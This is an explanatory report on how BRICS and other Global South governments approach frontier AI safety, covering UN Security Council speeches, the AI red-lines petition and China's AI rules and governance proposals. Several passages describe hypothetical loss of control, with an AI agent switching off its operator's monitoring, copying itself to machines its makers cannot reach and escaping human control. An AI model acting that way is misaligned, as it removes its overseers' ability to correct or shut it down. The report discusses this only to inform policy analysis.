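# How BRICS and Global South states position themselves on frontier AI safety

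## What BRICS, the Global South and frontier AI safety mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and some researchers and governments fear that such models could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. BRICS is a group of emerging economies named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its members and the other countries of the Global South, a political label for developing and emerging countries, are home to most of the world's people. Apart from China, they build almost no frontier models. Whether these states share a view of the dangers matters for any worldwide agreement about frontier AI, because developing countries make up a large majority of the United Nations and the effects of a failure would spread beyond the countries that built the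 model.

### Who belongs to BRICS

Jim O'Neill, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, coined "BRIC" in a 2001 paper on the growth prospects of Brazil, Russia, India and China, according to Reuters' *Factbox-The evolution of BRICS and its challenges today* (2026). The four countries' foreign ministers first met in September 2006, and their leaders held their first summit in June 2009. South Africa joined in 2011.

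A much larger expansion began in August 2023, when the leaders, meeting in Johannesburg, invited six more countries. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became members on 1 January 2024. Argentina declined because its new president, Javier Milei, preferred to align with the West (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Saudi Arabia gave no clear answer. At their October 2024 summit in Kazan, the leaders created a lesser status called partner country. Indonesia joined as a full member in January 2025. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) welcomes ten partner countries by name.

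| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Members | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, United Arab Emirates, Indonesia |
| On the official list of members, but has not confirmed that it joined | Saudi Arabia |
| Partner countries | Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |

BRICS invites its partners to sessions of the summit and of the foreign ministers' meetings, and they can attend other meetings only if the members agree. Partners may also endorse finished declarations. Brazil published these rules in a list of questions and answers when it chaired BRICS in 2025. Because only members agree the text, a BRICS declaration is poor evidence of what a partner such as Nigeria or Malaysia thinks unless that government has separately endorsed it.

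In *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Jiang (2026) counts about 3.8 billion people in the eleven countries on the official list, nearly half of humanity. Nearly three quarters of them live in India and China. The study puts the members' combined output at $29.2 trillion, about 28% of its figure for the world economy. BRICS itself advertises a 40% share, which is adjusted for differences in local prices.

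Saudi Arabia's membership in BRICS is unclear. On 1 January 2024, as Russia took over the chair, President Vladimir Putin announced five new members, including Saudi Arabia, and Saudi state television reported the news. Official Saudi media then removed every mention of it, and two weeks later a Saudi minister said that the government was still considering the invitation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Reuters (2025) reported that Riyadh was delaying because it was negotiating nuclear and technology deals with Washington and did not want to anger it. Saudi Arabia still sends delegations to BRICS meetings. It attended the 2025 summit "as an invited country to join", in the words of Saudi Gazette's *Prince Faisal leads Saudi delegation attending BRICS Summit in Brazil* (2025), and the Saudi newspaper Okaz used nearly the same wording for a ministers' meeting in May 2026.

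Official lists also leave it unclear whether Saudi Arabia is a BRICS member. Brazil's questions and answers give the number of members as ten but name eleven. A 2026 brief from India's Press Information Bureau includes Saudi Arabia among eleven members but omits it from the timeline of when members joined. The safest count is ten members plus Saudi Arabia, which attends without committing to membership. A joint BRICS position on AI is therefore weak evidence of Saudi policy.

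### How BRICS decides

BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different member each January, and that government organises and pays for the year's meetings. Nothing the leaders adopt is legally binding on members, and BRICS has no official who could check whether a member has kept its promises.

BRICS decisions need consensus, so any single member can block a joint declaration (The Hitavada, 2026, *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus*). Members do use that power. Foreign ministers failed to agree on a communiqué in Rio de Janeiro in April 2025 and again in New Delhi in May 2026, when Iran and the UAE were on opposite sides of the war between the United States and Iran. India had brought the members to agreement by the September 2026 summit. *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions*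 (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026) cites four sources who said negotiators had settled on a text that would condemn unilateral aggression by any country and would probably name none.

The Rio declaration's paragraph on Ukraine handles disagreement more bluntly. The leaders "recall our national positions", which lets them all approve the document without agreeing on the issue.

BRICS adopts its statements on AI by consensus, so a sentence in a declaration is one that no member cared enough to block. One government may have wanted it strongly while the other nine were indifferent. Omissions are even harder to interpret. If a declaration doesn't mention loss of control over AI, perhaps nobody raised the subject, or perhaps one government had it removed.

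There is also no particular reason to expect these countries to agree about AI. The founders chose new members by criteria unrelated to technology: geographic balance, good relations with the existing members, support for reform of the United Nations and its Security Council, and no use of unilateral sanctions. The members also disagree about what the group is for. According to Reuters, Russia and China treat it as a counterweight to the West, while India and Brazil see it as a forum for economics and reform. Chellaney (2026), in *The BRICS at 20*, judges that it has done well as a platform on which emerging economies cooperate and keep their strategic autonomy, but will disappoint anyone who expected a tightly integrated alliance. On that reading, a common AI policy would be a surprise, and the lack of one would not be a failure.

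### The Global South and the Group of 77

BRICS leaders often claim to speak for a much larger set of countries. In Rio they declared that their countries play "a pivotal role in voicing the concerns and priorities of the Global South", but the countries outside the group never gave them that role.

The Global South has no membership list. BRICS defines it as developing countries located mainly in the Southern Hemisphere, but this description is loose because India and China both lie north of the equator. Russia, a founder of BRICS, is not a developing country in the usual sense and is included in the Global South only as a political courtesy.

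The Group of 77 and China is the nearest thing to an organised Global South at the United Nations. Seventy-seven developing countries formed the group in 1964 to negotiate together, and it now has more than 130 members. China works with the group but does not regard itself as a member, so the name lists it separately. Russia is not a member. BRICS has 21 members and partners, so more than a hundred states in the Group of 77 have no part in it. Many of them are small and poor, with few officials who work on AI, and they have more reason to rely on a common negotiating position than Brazil or India does.

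A phrase like "the Global South wants" can mean three different things. The ten or eleven BRICS governments may have agreed on a text, the Group of 77 may have taken a common position in a UN negotiation, or a single government, often a summit host, may be speaking on behalf of everyone else.

### What counts as frontier AI safety

As of late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models trail them by some months, and the gap may be wider than released products suggest, because the leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run and change them. Apart from China, no BRICS member has a developer at this level. Jiang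 acknowledges that the members as a group face serious constraints in frontier algorithms and in making high-end chips.

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from these models. One worry is misuse, in which a model enables someone to do deliberate harm. For example, a person with no training in biology might get step-by-step help in producing a dangerous virus.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen without a malicious user. For example, a company might give an AI agent a long task and access to its servers. The agent might treat the company's monitoring software as an obstacle, switch it off, and copy itself to machines the company cannot reach. By the time the staff noticed, they could not shut it down.

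Existential risk is defined by the severity of the possible outcome, either human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Both misuse and loss of control could lead to such an outcome. A malicious group might release an engineered virus that kills nearly everyone, or AI systems that already run armies, power grids and factories might pursue goals incompatible with human survival after people have lost the ability to intervene. A government can take both risks seriously and still consider extinction far-fetched.

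These dangers differ from the harms that AI already does. A bank's lending software may reject applicants from a minority group, a call centre may replace its staff with AI, and a political party may flood an election with fake videos. These harms are just as important, and for many governments they are more urgent, but they do not require a frontier model. A national regulator can inspect a bank's software and order changes. To prevent a loss of control, someone has to test the model before release and be able to halt its development. For nearly every country in the Global South, the people who could do this are abroad.

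Official language blurs the distinction. In the Rio declaration, the leaders ask that global governance of AI "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries. The paragraph does not specify which risks, so it could cover both extinction and biased lending (the leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance at the same summit). "Security" is also ambiguous. Under the heading of security imperatives, Jiang discusses dependence on Western technology and rich countries' hold over the rules, which are concerns about who controls AI rather than whether anyone can control it. How often a government uses the word "safety" is therefore not a guide to its view of frontier AI.

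### A ladder of evidence

Governments express positions in ways that commit them to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest commitment, these can be ranked as a speech, a signed declaration, a recorded vote, a funded institution and a binding law.

A speech commits a government to almost nothing. At the New Delhi summit Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said that the Global South must have an equal part in developing future technologies and in writing the rules for them. His speech is good evidence that India wants to claim this theme as its own, but it doesn't bind India to any spending or rule, and a later prime minister could drop the theme without explanation.

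A signed declaration requires more of a government, because officials have to negotiate the wording and other governments can quote it back to them. It still requires little when the text is general and nobody checks compliance. When a group works by consensus, it is also hard to tell from a signature how much each government wanted the text.

A funded institution needs money from a finance ministry every year, which leaves less for other programmes. It also employs people who know the subject and have an interest in keeping the work going. BRICS has built such an institution in development finance, the New Development Bank, which was founded in 2015 and has approved 139 projects worth nearly $43 billion. For frontier AI, the relevant institution is an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its budget and its access to the models also matter.

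Binding law ranks highest. It imposes duties on companies, which may lobby against it or invest elsewhere, and it lets regulators or courts punish violations. Repealing it takes another political fight. A government that legislates against a danger has usually decided that reducing the danger is worth real losses.

The ladder measures cost, so we also need to check what each action is about. Jiang documents that all eleven countries on the BRICS list had published a national AI strategy or policy by 2024, beginning with China and the UAE in 2017. These show that governments care about AI, but a plan to modernise agriculture with it, however well funded, is not evidence of a position on loss of control, and neither is a strict law on fake videos. A speech that names loss of control can be better evidence of that position than an expensive programme about something else.

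Recorded votes at the United Nations belong in the middle of the ladder. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind the states that vote for them, but there are good reasons to take the votes seriously. The UN publishes how each state voted, so a government cannot hide its position behind a bloc's, as it can in a BRICS declaration. Every state votes on the same text, so their positions can be compared directly, unlike speeches. Votes can also have diplomatic consequences, since the sponsors notice who voted against them, and a government that later changes its mind will have to explain its earlier vote.

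The main weakness of votes as evidence is that they don't show a state's motive. A state may vote yes to please the sponsor, or no because it dislikes the sponsor, with little thought for AI. A small delegation may follow its regional group because nobody in the capital has read the draft. A single vote is therefore weak evidence, and a series of votes on texts from rival sponsors is much better. A government that supports both an American and a Chinese resolution on AI is probably either responding to the subject itself or trying to offend neither sponsor. The statements that delegates make to explain their votes can help distinguish these motives. Many UN texts pass without a vote, however, which leaves no record of individual states' choices, only a consensus that is ambiguous.

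## Why most of these governments put access before catastrophic risk

Developing countries ask for access to AI far more often than for limits on it. Their ministers want computing power, training and a part in writing the rules, and few mention a loss of human control. A government might have several reasons for these priorities, and it could hold most of them without believing that frontier AI is safe.

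The richest evidence comes from debates in the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, and discussed the subject again in December 2024, September 2025 and twice in late 2026. The September 2025 meeting is the most useful because dozens of countries outside the Council also spoke. The quotations below come from the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the first sitting, and from United Nations transcripts of the two sittings that followed. Speech-recognition software produced all three, so some words may be wrong.

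### Few developers and little computing power

China aside, these countries have no frontier developers. Ecuador's foreign minister told the Council that advances in AI remain "concentrated in a small number of countries and companies". If American and Chinese companies make their models safer, every country benefits, including those that did not push for it. But a country that lacks AI for its clinics and schools bears the whole loss itself. Even a minister who takes extinction seriously might therefore work on access first and hope that others deal with the danger.

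This can't be the full explanation, though. A country with no frontier company also loses no business when such companies are regulated, so it should find strict rules easy to support. Most of these governments are wary of such rules anyway, which suggests that they expect the rules to disadvantage them in some way.

Figures on computing power help show what these governments fear losing. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Africa's internet coverage was 38%, against a world average above 68%, and only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. Nepal's delegate listed weak infrastructure, a shortage of skills and reliance on foreign platforms. Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, called the result "a form of data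 colonization", in which developing countries supply data and talent and then depend on technology from abroad.

A shortage of computing power also limits what a country can do about safety, because testing an advanced model takes chips and trained staff. Capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, data, training and institutions, can therefore serve both access and safety. In one speech, the Maldives asked for both a global facility through which small island states could get computing power, safe models and cheap finance, and independent audits of high-risk systems.

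The two leading AI powers are also willing to offer access. China's vice foreign minister promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, promoted an American programme to export complete packages of AI technology. A government that asks for access can hope for offers from both countries, but if it asked for limits on frontier models, it would be asking them to restrain their own companies.

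### Rules written elsewhere

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, counted which countries were parties to seven prominent AI rule-making initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all seven, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none. Those 118 are about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members.

The count leaves out three texts that developing countries took part in: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It therefore measures exclusion from smaller groups, not from global rule-making in general. But a smaller group can matter more than a universal body if its members include the countries where the developers are based.

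Jiang describes how such exclusion can constrain a government's own laws. The G7, a group of rich democracies, began its own process on AI rules in 2023. The European Union passed binding laws, and multinational companies apply these worldwide because they want to sell in Europe. A BRICS government drafting its own law then has to fit that law around rules it had no part in writing. Jiang calls this a potential monopoly over rules and urges BRICS to act together against it.

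The same study complains that the United States and Europe rarely discuss digital capacity-building when they talk about governing AI. That is too strong for the 2025 debate, where Austria asked for sustained investment in capacity-building for developing countries and Malta urged states to share expertise and technology. The complaint is easier to defend when it is about agendas, which is how the South Centre, a Geneva policy organisation run by developing countries, makes it. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) blames the recent spread of high-level AI events for a framework that pushes many developing countries' priorities to the margins. It presents the AI summit that India hosted in 2026 as a model for doing better.

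Russia presses this grievance hardest. Its delegate told the Council in 2025 that the AI summits at Bletchley in Britain, Seoul and Paris did not reflect everyone's views, and asked who would decide which uses of AI count as responsible. Russia has its own quarrel with the summits' hosts, so its objection is poor evidence of what African or Latin American governments think. But Kenya also asks who decides. Kabogo said that developing countries must be co-authors of the new order and "not mere rule takers".

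### Memories of technology denial

Some governments see proposed safety limits as a way to deny them the technology. India's delegate said that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and that "access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted". India has faced such restrictions before. It stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and for decades could buy little nuclear technology abroad. Indonesia's foreign minister said that global governance "must not limit access to AI". Venezuela wanted cooperation free of sanctions, and China condemned "high fences around a small yard", its usual phrase for American controls on technologies such as advanced chips.

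Belarus's foreign minister went further, accusing the West of lowering a technological curtain between itself and the rest of the world and of dragging most countries into neocolonialism.

African speakers drew on an older history. Attaf said that colonisation had made Africa miss the industrial revolution and that it did not intend to miss this one, but in the same speech he refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, saw the danger in what other people had done with powerful inventions, recalling that ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had then killed them in great numbers.

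These memories support different policies. A government that remembers being shut out will resist controls on the spread of AI, whereas one that remembers being harmed by other people's technology has a reason to want controls on those who own it. Algeria expressed both. Colonial memory is therefore mainly an argument against rules that bind latecomers but not the leaders, and it doesn't settle the case against frontier safety rules in general.

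### What governments told the Security Council

The table sorts a selection of speakers from September 2025, including Russia, by the danger they named.

| State | BRICS status | Words used | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | None | Red lines on "recursive self improvement, autonomous replication" | Loss of control, and help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Belarus | Partner | AI "could doom humankind if it spirals out of control" | Human survival |
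| Russia | Member | The AI race could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future" | Human survival |
| China | Member | "ensure that AI remains under human control" | Loss of control in general terms, autonomous weapons |
| Qatar | None | "any lack of human control poses a significant risk" | Loss of control in general terms |
| Egypt | Member | Future AI with "knowledge that is beyond the human capacity" | AGI, with a call for ethical standards |
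| Ecuador | None | Rivalry may "lead to a technological arms race" | Frontier AI as a contest between states |
| Brazil | Member | "the lives of millions could be at the mercy of a software error" | Military AI, including nuclear systems |
| Indonesia | Member | "humans must stay in command" | Military AI, including nuclear systems |
| India | Member | "stigmatization of technologies should be avoided" | Military AI, restricted access |
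| United Arab Emirates | Member | "a new frontier for conflict" | Misuse and proliferation |
| Pakistan | None | "AI lowers the threshold for use of force" | Military AI, disinformation, monopoly |
| Malaysia | Partner | AI used "to kill and destroy with devastating efficiency" | Military AI in Gaza |
| Kenya | None | "Deep fakes and sophisticated disinformation erode public trust" | Cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons, dependence |
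| Bangladesh | None | "online disinformation can spread very quickly" | Disinformation |

Guatemala's statement was the most specific. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council could consider red lines against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and autonomous replication (AI that copies itself to new machines without permission). Both are central to technical accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Guatemala has no frontier developer and is not in BRICS.

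Belarus and Russia used more dramatic language but proposed no comparable limit. The Belarusian minister quoted President Alexander Lukashenko when discussing self-learning weapons, then backed China's plan for a world organisation on AI. Russia's delegate compared an unsafe AI race to the arms race, but spent much of the speech arguing that the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss it.

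The seven BRICS members in the table did not describe the same danger in their speeches. Only Russia spoke of a danger to human survival. China spoke of human control, Egypt of AGI, and the other four of military use, misuse or access.

We shouldn't read too much into the silence about loss of control. The meeting was about international peace and security, and its concept paper listed military uses among the topics for states to discuss, so a delegate with a few minutes would naturally turn to autonomous weapons. But before the governments spoke, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, had warned the Council that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control".

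Official summaries can also make the concern look broader than it was. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press account of the first sitting, attributes to "speakers" the view that misused or weaponised AI could threaten humanity's existence. The presidents of South Korea and Slovenia spoke in such terms, but most speakers from developing countries did not.

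The other debates offer limited evidence, but it fits this pattern. In July 2023, the clearest warning about extinction came from Yi Zeng, an invited Chinese scientist, who said the world needed strategies to prevent it (Glenn 2023, *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*). At the same meeting, Brazil and Ghana asked for a whole-of-society approach to governing AI (Digital Watch, *UNSC meeting*). Guyana, Algeria and Sierra Leone were among the speakers at the December 2024 meeting, which the United States chaired (Digital Watch, *9821st meeting*).

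In September 2026 France brought frontier AI before the UN Security Council. Russia's delegate said that reducing the risks starts with human control over AI, and that each state should decide its own controls. China asked for equal weight on development and security. Both statements appear in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Two months later the Council had returned to discussing drones and targeting, and the Secretary-General told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

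### Is existential risk a distraction?

Some critics of the focus on existential risk argue that it distracts governments from present harms. A small ministry has few officials who understand AI, and working on a hypothetical takeover leaves them less time to deal with biased software or fake videos that are hurting people now. A separate criticism is that the focus serves the companies already in the lead. Licences, safety tests and security requirements are expensive, and those companies can best afford them. On this view, talk of extinction helps them keep competitors out of the market.

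Officials from the Global South make parts of this argument. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Enrique Ochoa, told the Council that the risks of military AI are "tangible", and gave the example of biased facial recognition that picks the wrong target. Abdulla Khalil, the foreign minister of the Maldives, said the question was "not what AI can do, but who it serves and who it harms". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closest to the claim about interests. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Lula told the 2025 BRICS summit AI must not become a privilege for a handful of countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". In these statements, the three officials address what deserves attention first and who holds the power, without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe.

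The United States issued the bluntest denial of existential risk in the 2025 debate. Kratsios called "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress and, in the same sentence, listed "social equity" as another ideological fixation. Washington is therefore an awkward ally for anyone who thinks that existential risk distracts from discrimination.

At the Council's September 2026 meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described risks from the kind of system their companies build, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A sceptical delegate could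 cite all this in support of the claim about interests, seeing it as a plan to license today's leading companies and refuse everyone else.

But a warning can be true even if a company benefits from it, and Bengio does not run one of these companies. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts work on. Some measures also address both kinds of harm, which weakens the claim about attention. Bengio and Altman each asked for a system for reporting AI incidents, which could record a discriminatory program as well as an AI agent that escapes human control.

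How much a safety rule affects latecomers depends mostly on its scope. A licence required only for frontier models would affect almost no company in Africa or Latin America. But a ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models would take away free models that researchers and start-ups in poorer countries can adapt. The objection that safety rules protect incumbents is therefore much stronger against the ban than against the licence.

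### Why weaker states may have more to lose

The opposing argument starts from the same inequality, because a country that played no part in building a dangerous system may be the least able to cope when it fails. If an AI agent escaped human control and disrupted banking software around the world, a rich country would have response teams and backup systems, while a poor one with a single national payment network might be unable to pay its nurses. An engineered virus would also do the most damage where there are few laboratories and hospital beds.

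Several governments have made similar arguments. Kabogo told the Council that rich countries should treat the technological divide as a matter of "shared security" rather than charity, because countries without their own experts are open to espionage and manipulation. Trinidad and Tobago's foreign minister, Sean Sobers, said that the dangers of military AI "are magnified" for a small island state. Nepal's delegate warned that without global norms on safety, countries like Nepal could be sidelined and "vulnerable to unintended consequences". The advocacy group Encode Justice (2025) applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, which it expects to destabilise regions with fragile institutions and frequent conflict.

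These speakers were mostly thinking of cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons. It is reasonable to extend their argument to a loss of control over frontier models, but Kenya didn't do so in its speech.

Vulnerability also doesn't determine which remedy a government chooses. Kenya called for investment in AI and cybersecurity skills in each region, which is another request for capacity. *Bridging the international AI governance divide*, a report by contributors from eight Global South countries, recommends AI safety institutes in the Global South for a similar reason. Local skills would help against many failures, such as an attack on a power grid, but would do little against a system that its own developer could no longer stop. Protection from such a system has to come from limits where the model is built, and this is the strongest reason for a country without frontier developers to give catastrophic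 risk higher priority.

### Who signed the call for red lines

Individuals in these countries have gone further than their governments. On 22 September 2025, two days before the Council's open debate, campaigners launched a petition for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. It asks governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed.

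The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and a former Argentine minister, Gustavo Béliz. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, also signed, as did organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, Yi Zeng, and the AI company Z.ai.

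No government is among the petition's named signatories. The closest is Adetola Salau, a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister, but an adviser's signature does not commit Nigeria. Santos and Sagasti no longer hold the offices that would let them commit their governments.

The signatures are also a loose guide to the signatories' concerns. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its examples range from uncontrolled cyber agents to mass surveillance and child safety, so a human-rights group could sign without having a view on loss of control.

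Guatemala's speech is the clearest link between the petition and a government. Bengio had told the Council about the petition on 24 September, and Martínez proposed his red lines the next day. A year later, about three months before the petition's deadline, Amodei was still suggesting to the Council that it begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

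## China: domestic safety rules and proposals for world governance

China is the only BRICS member whose government can order the developer of a near-frontier model to change it. If China put red lines for AI into law, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) would have to obey, whereas Guatemala could put its own red lines into law without any company having to alter a training run. Chinese rules therefore address the danger directly, and complying with them takes Chinese companies time and money.

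China's leader, Xi Jinping (2026), opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. Chinese law, however, deals mostly with dangers other than loss of control.

### One word for safety and security

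The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a translator has to pick one, and the choice can look arbitrary. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a document officially titled "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English. The "safety" in that title and the "security" in the committee's full name are the same word in Chinese. The state newspaper China Daily used the phrase "AI security risks" in an article on the framework.

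An English reader may take "AI safety" to mean stopping a model from deceiving or escaping its makers, and "AI security" to mean defending the state. A Chinese official can mean either or both, and may also mean keeping forbidden political material from the public. Phrases like "human control" or "self-replication" therefore show more clearly what a translated text means, because they are harder to read as references to censorship.

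### What a developer must do before release

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it followed in 2025.

To register an AI model in China, a company must first check its training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed dangers, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company files the results and a description of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials also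 question the model themselves before registering it.

This is a real licensing system, which few governments have. But the 31 dangers are mostly about what a model might say. They include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and unreliable medical information, and none involves a model escaping its operator's control.

The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A laboratory could run a powerful agent on its own servers for months before this assessment applied. If the agent switched off its monitoring during that time, China's system for checking AI would not cover it.

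These priorities go back to China's first AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment identified the three most concrete as those on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic images and video (2022) and generative AI (2023), and found that controlling information was a central aim of all three.

Newer rules have a wider scope. On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). The measures build on an earlier system in which each institution is mainly responsible for reviewing its own projects. Further rules followed in July, including some on AI agents and on AI that imitates people. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao interprets these as a move from broad principles to detailed duties based on risk. The rules on agents are the most relevant to frontier AI safety,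 because an agent that acts for hours without supervision is more likely to cause problems than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

China still has no general AI law. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. Scholars have written drafts, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

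### The advisory framework on catastrophic risk

Chinese experts discuss the most serious AI risks in the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which TC260 released in September of that year. The framework covers AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take control from people. It also covers misuse, including the possibility that a model could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

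Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee kept the structure, divided the risks into finer categories and added the idea of grading AI systems so that riskier ones get stricter treatment. It also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported.

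In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) regard the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. They found growing concern about loss of control and about the misuse of open-source models. The views of experts and advisers are not necessarily those of the Politburo, but a regulator that publishes such a commentary under its own name is at least comfortable with the argument.

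The framework is advisory, but it can still affect companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a cautious CAC that has not rushed to pass more binding rules since 2023 and maintains its influence through TC260's updates. Developers that need the CAC's approval for a chatbot have good reason to read those updates. The framework may also preview later requirements, since the tests for generative AI began as a committee's technical document and became a national standard. At present, though, a Chinese company would break no rule by ignoring the framework's pages on loss of control.

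### Who tests Chinese models for frontier risks

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute. Its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who both signed the call for red lines. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but it has no legal power to stop a release and depends on its members' laboratories.

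One of those members, the Shanghai laboratory, published evaluations in July 2025 that tested leading Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed its red lines.

Another state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The think tank also acknowledged in a report that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but ranked this danger as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

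That ranking is probably the most candid evidence of how the Chinese establishment weighs loss of control, because it was not written to please a foreign audience. It neither dismisses the risk nor puts it near the top. According to the same newsletter, the government's white paper on arms control raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out biological misuse and cyberattacks.

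Chinese developers have promised more than the rules require. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and to be more open about the results. The 2023 measures do not require them to publish tests of whether their models could help with weapons or escape control. Outsiders therefore know more about these risks from public laboratories, which test models after release, than from the companies, which could act before release.

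### From the 2023 initiative to the Xiong'an Vision

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It contains 11 proposals on development, security and governance, according to a commentary reposted by LINE Today. TC260 wrote the first version of its framework partly to implement the initiative. According to the Gansu government's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good*, China later sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus, and published a plan to help developing countries build their skills.

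The organisers of the 2025 World AI Conference released a broader plan, which Xinhua published in full as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". On the same day, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

| Proposal | On safety | For developing countries |
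|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control; testing according to level of risk | A greater voice; an equal right to develop AI |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment; sharing of information about threats; emergency response | Computing infrastructure, open source, training |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, signed July 2026 | Development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | Capacity-building and practical cooperation |
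| Xiong'an Vision, October 2026 | Human control; prevention of misuse | Equal participation through the UN; open source; easier access |

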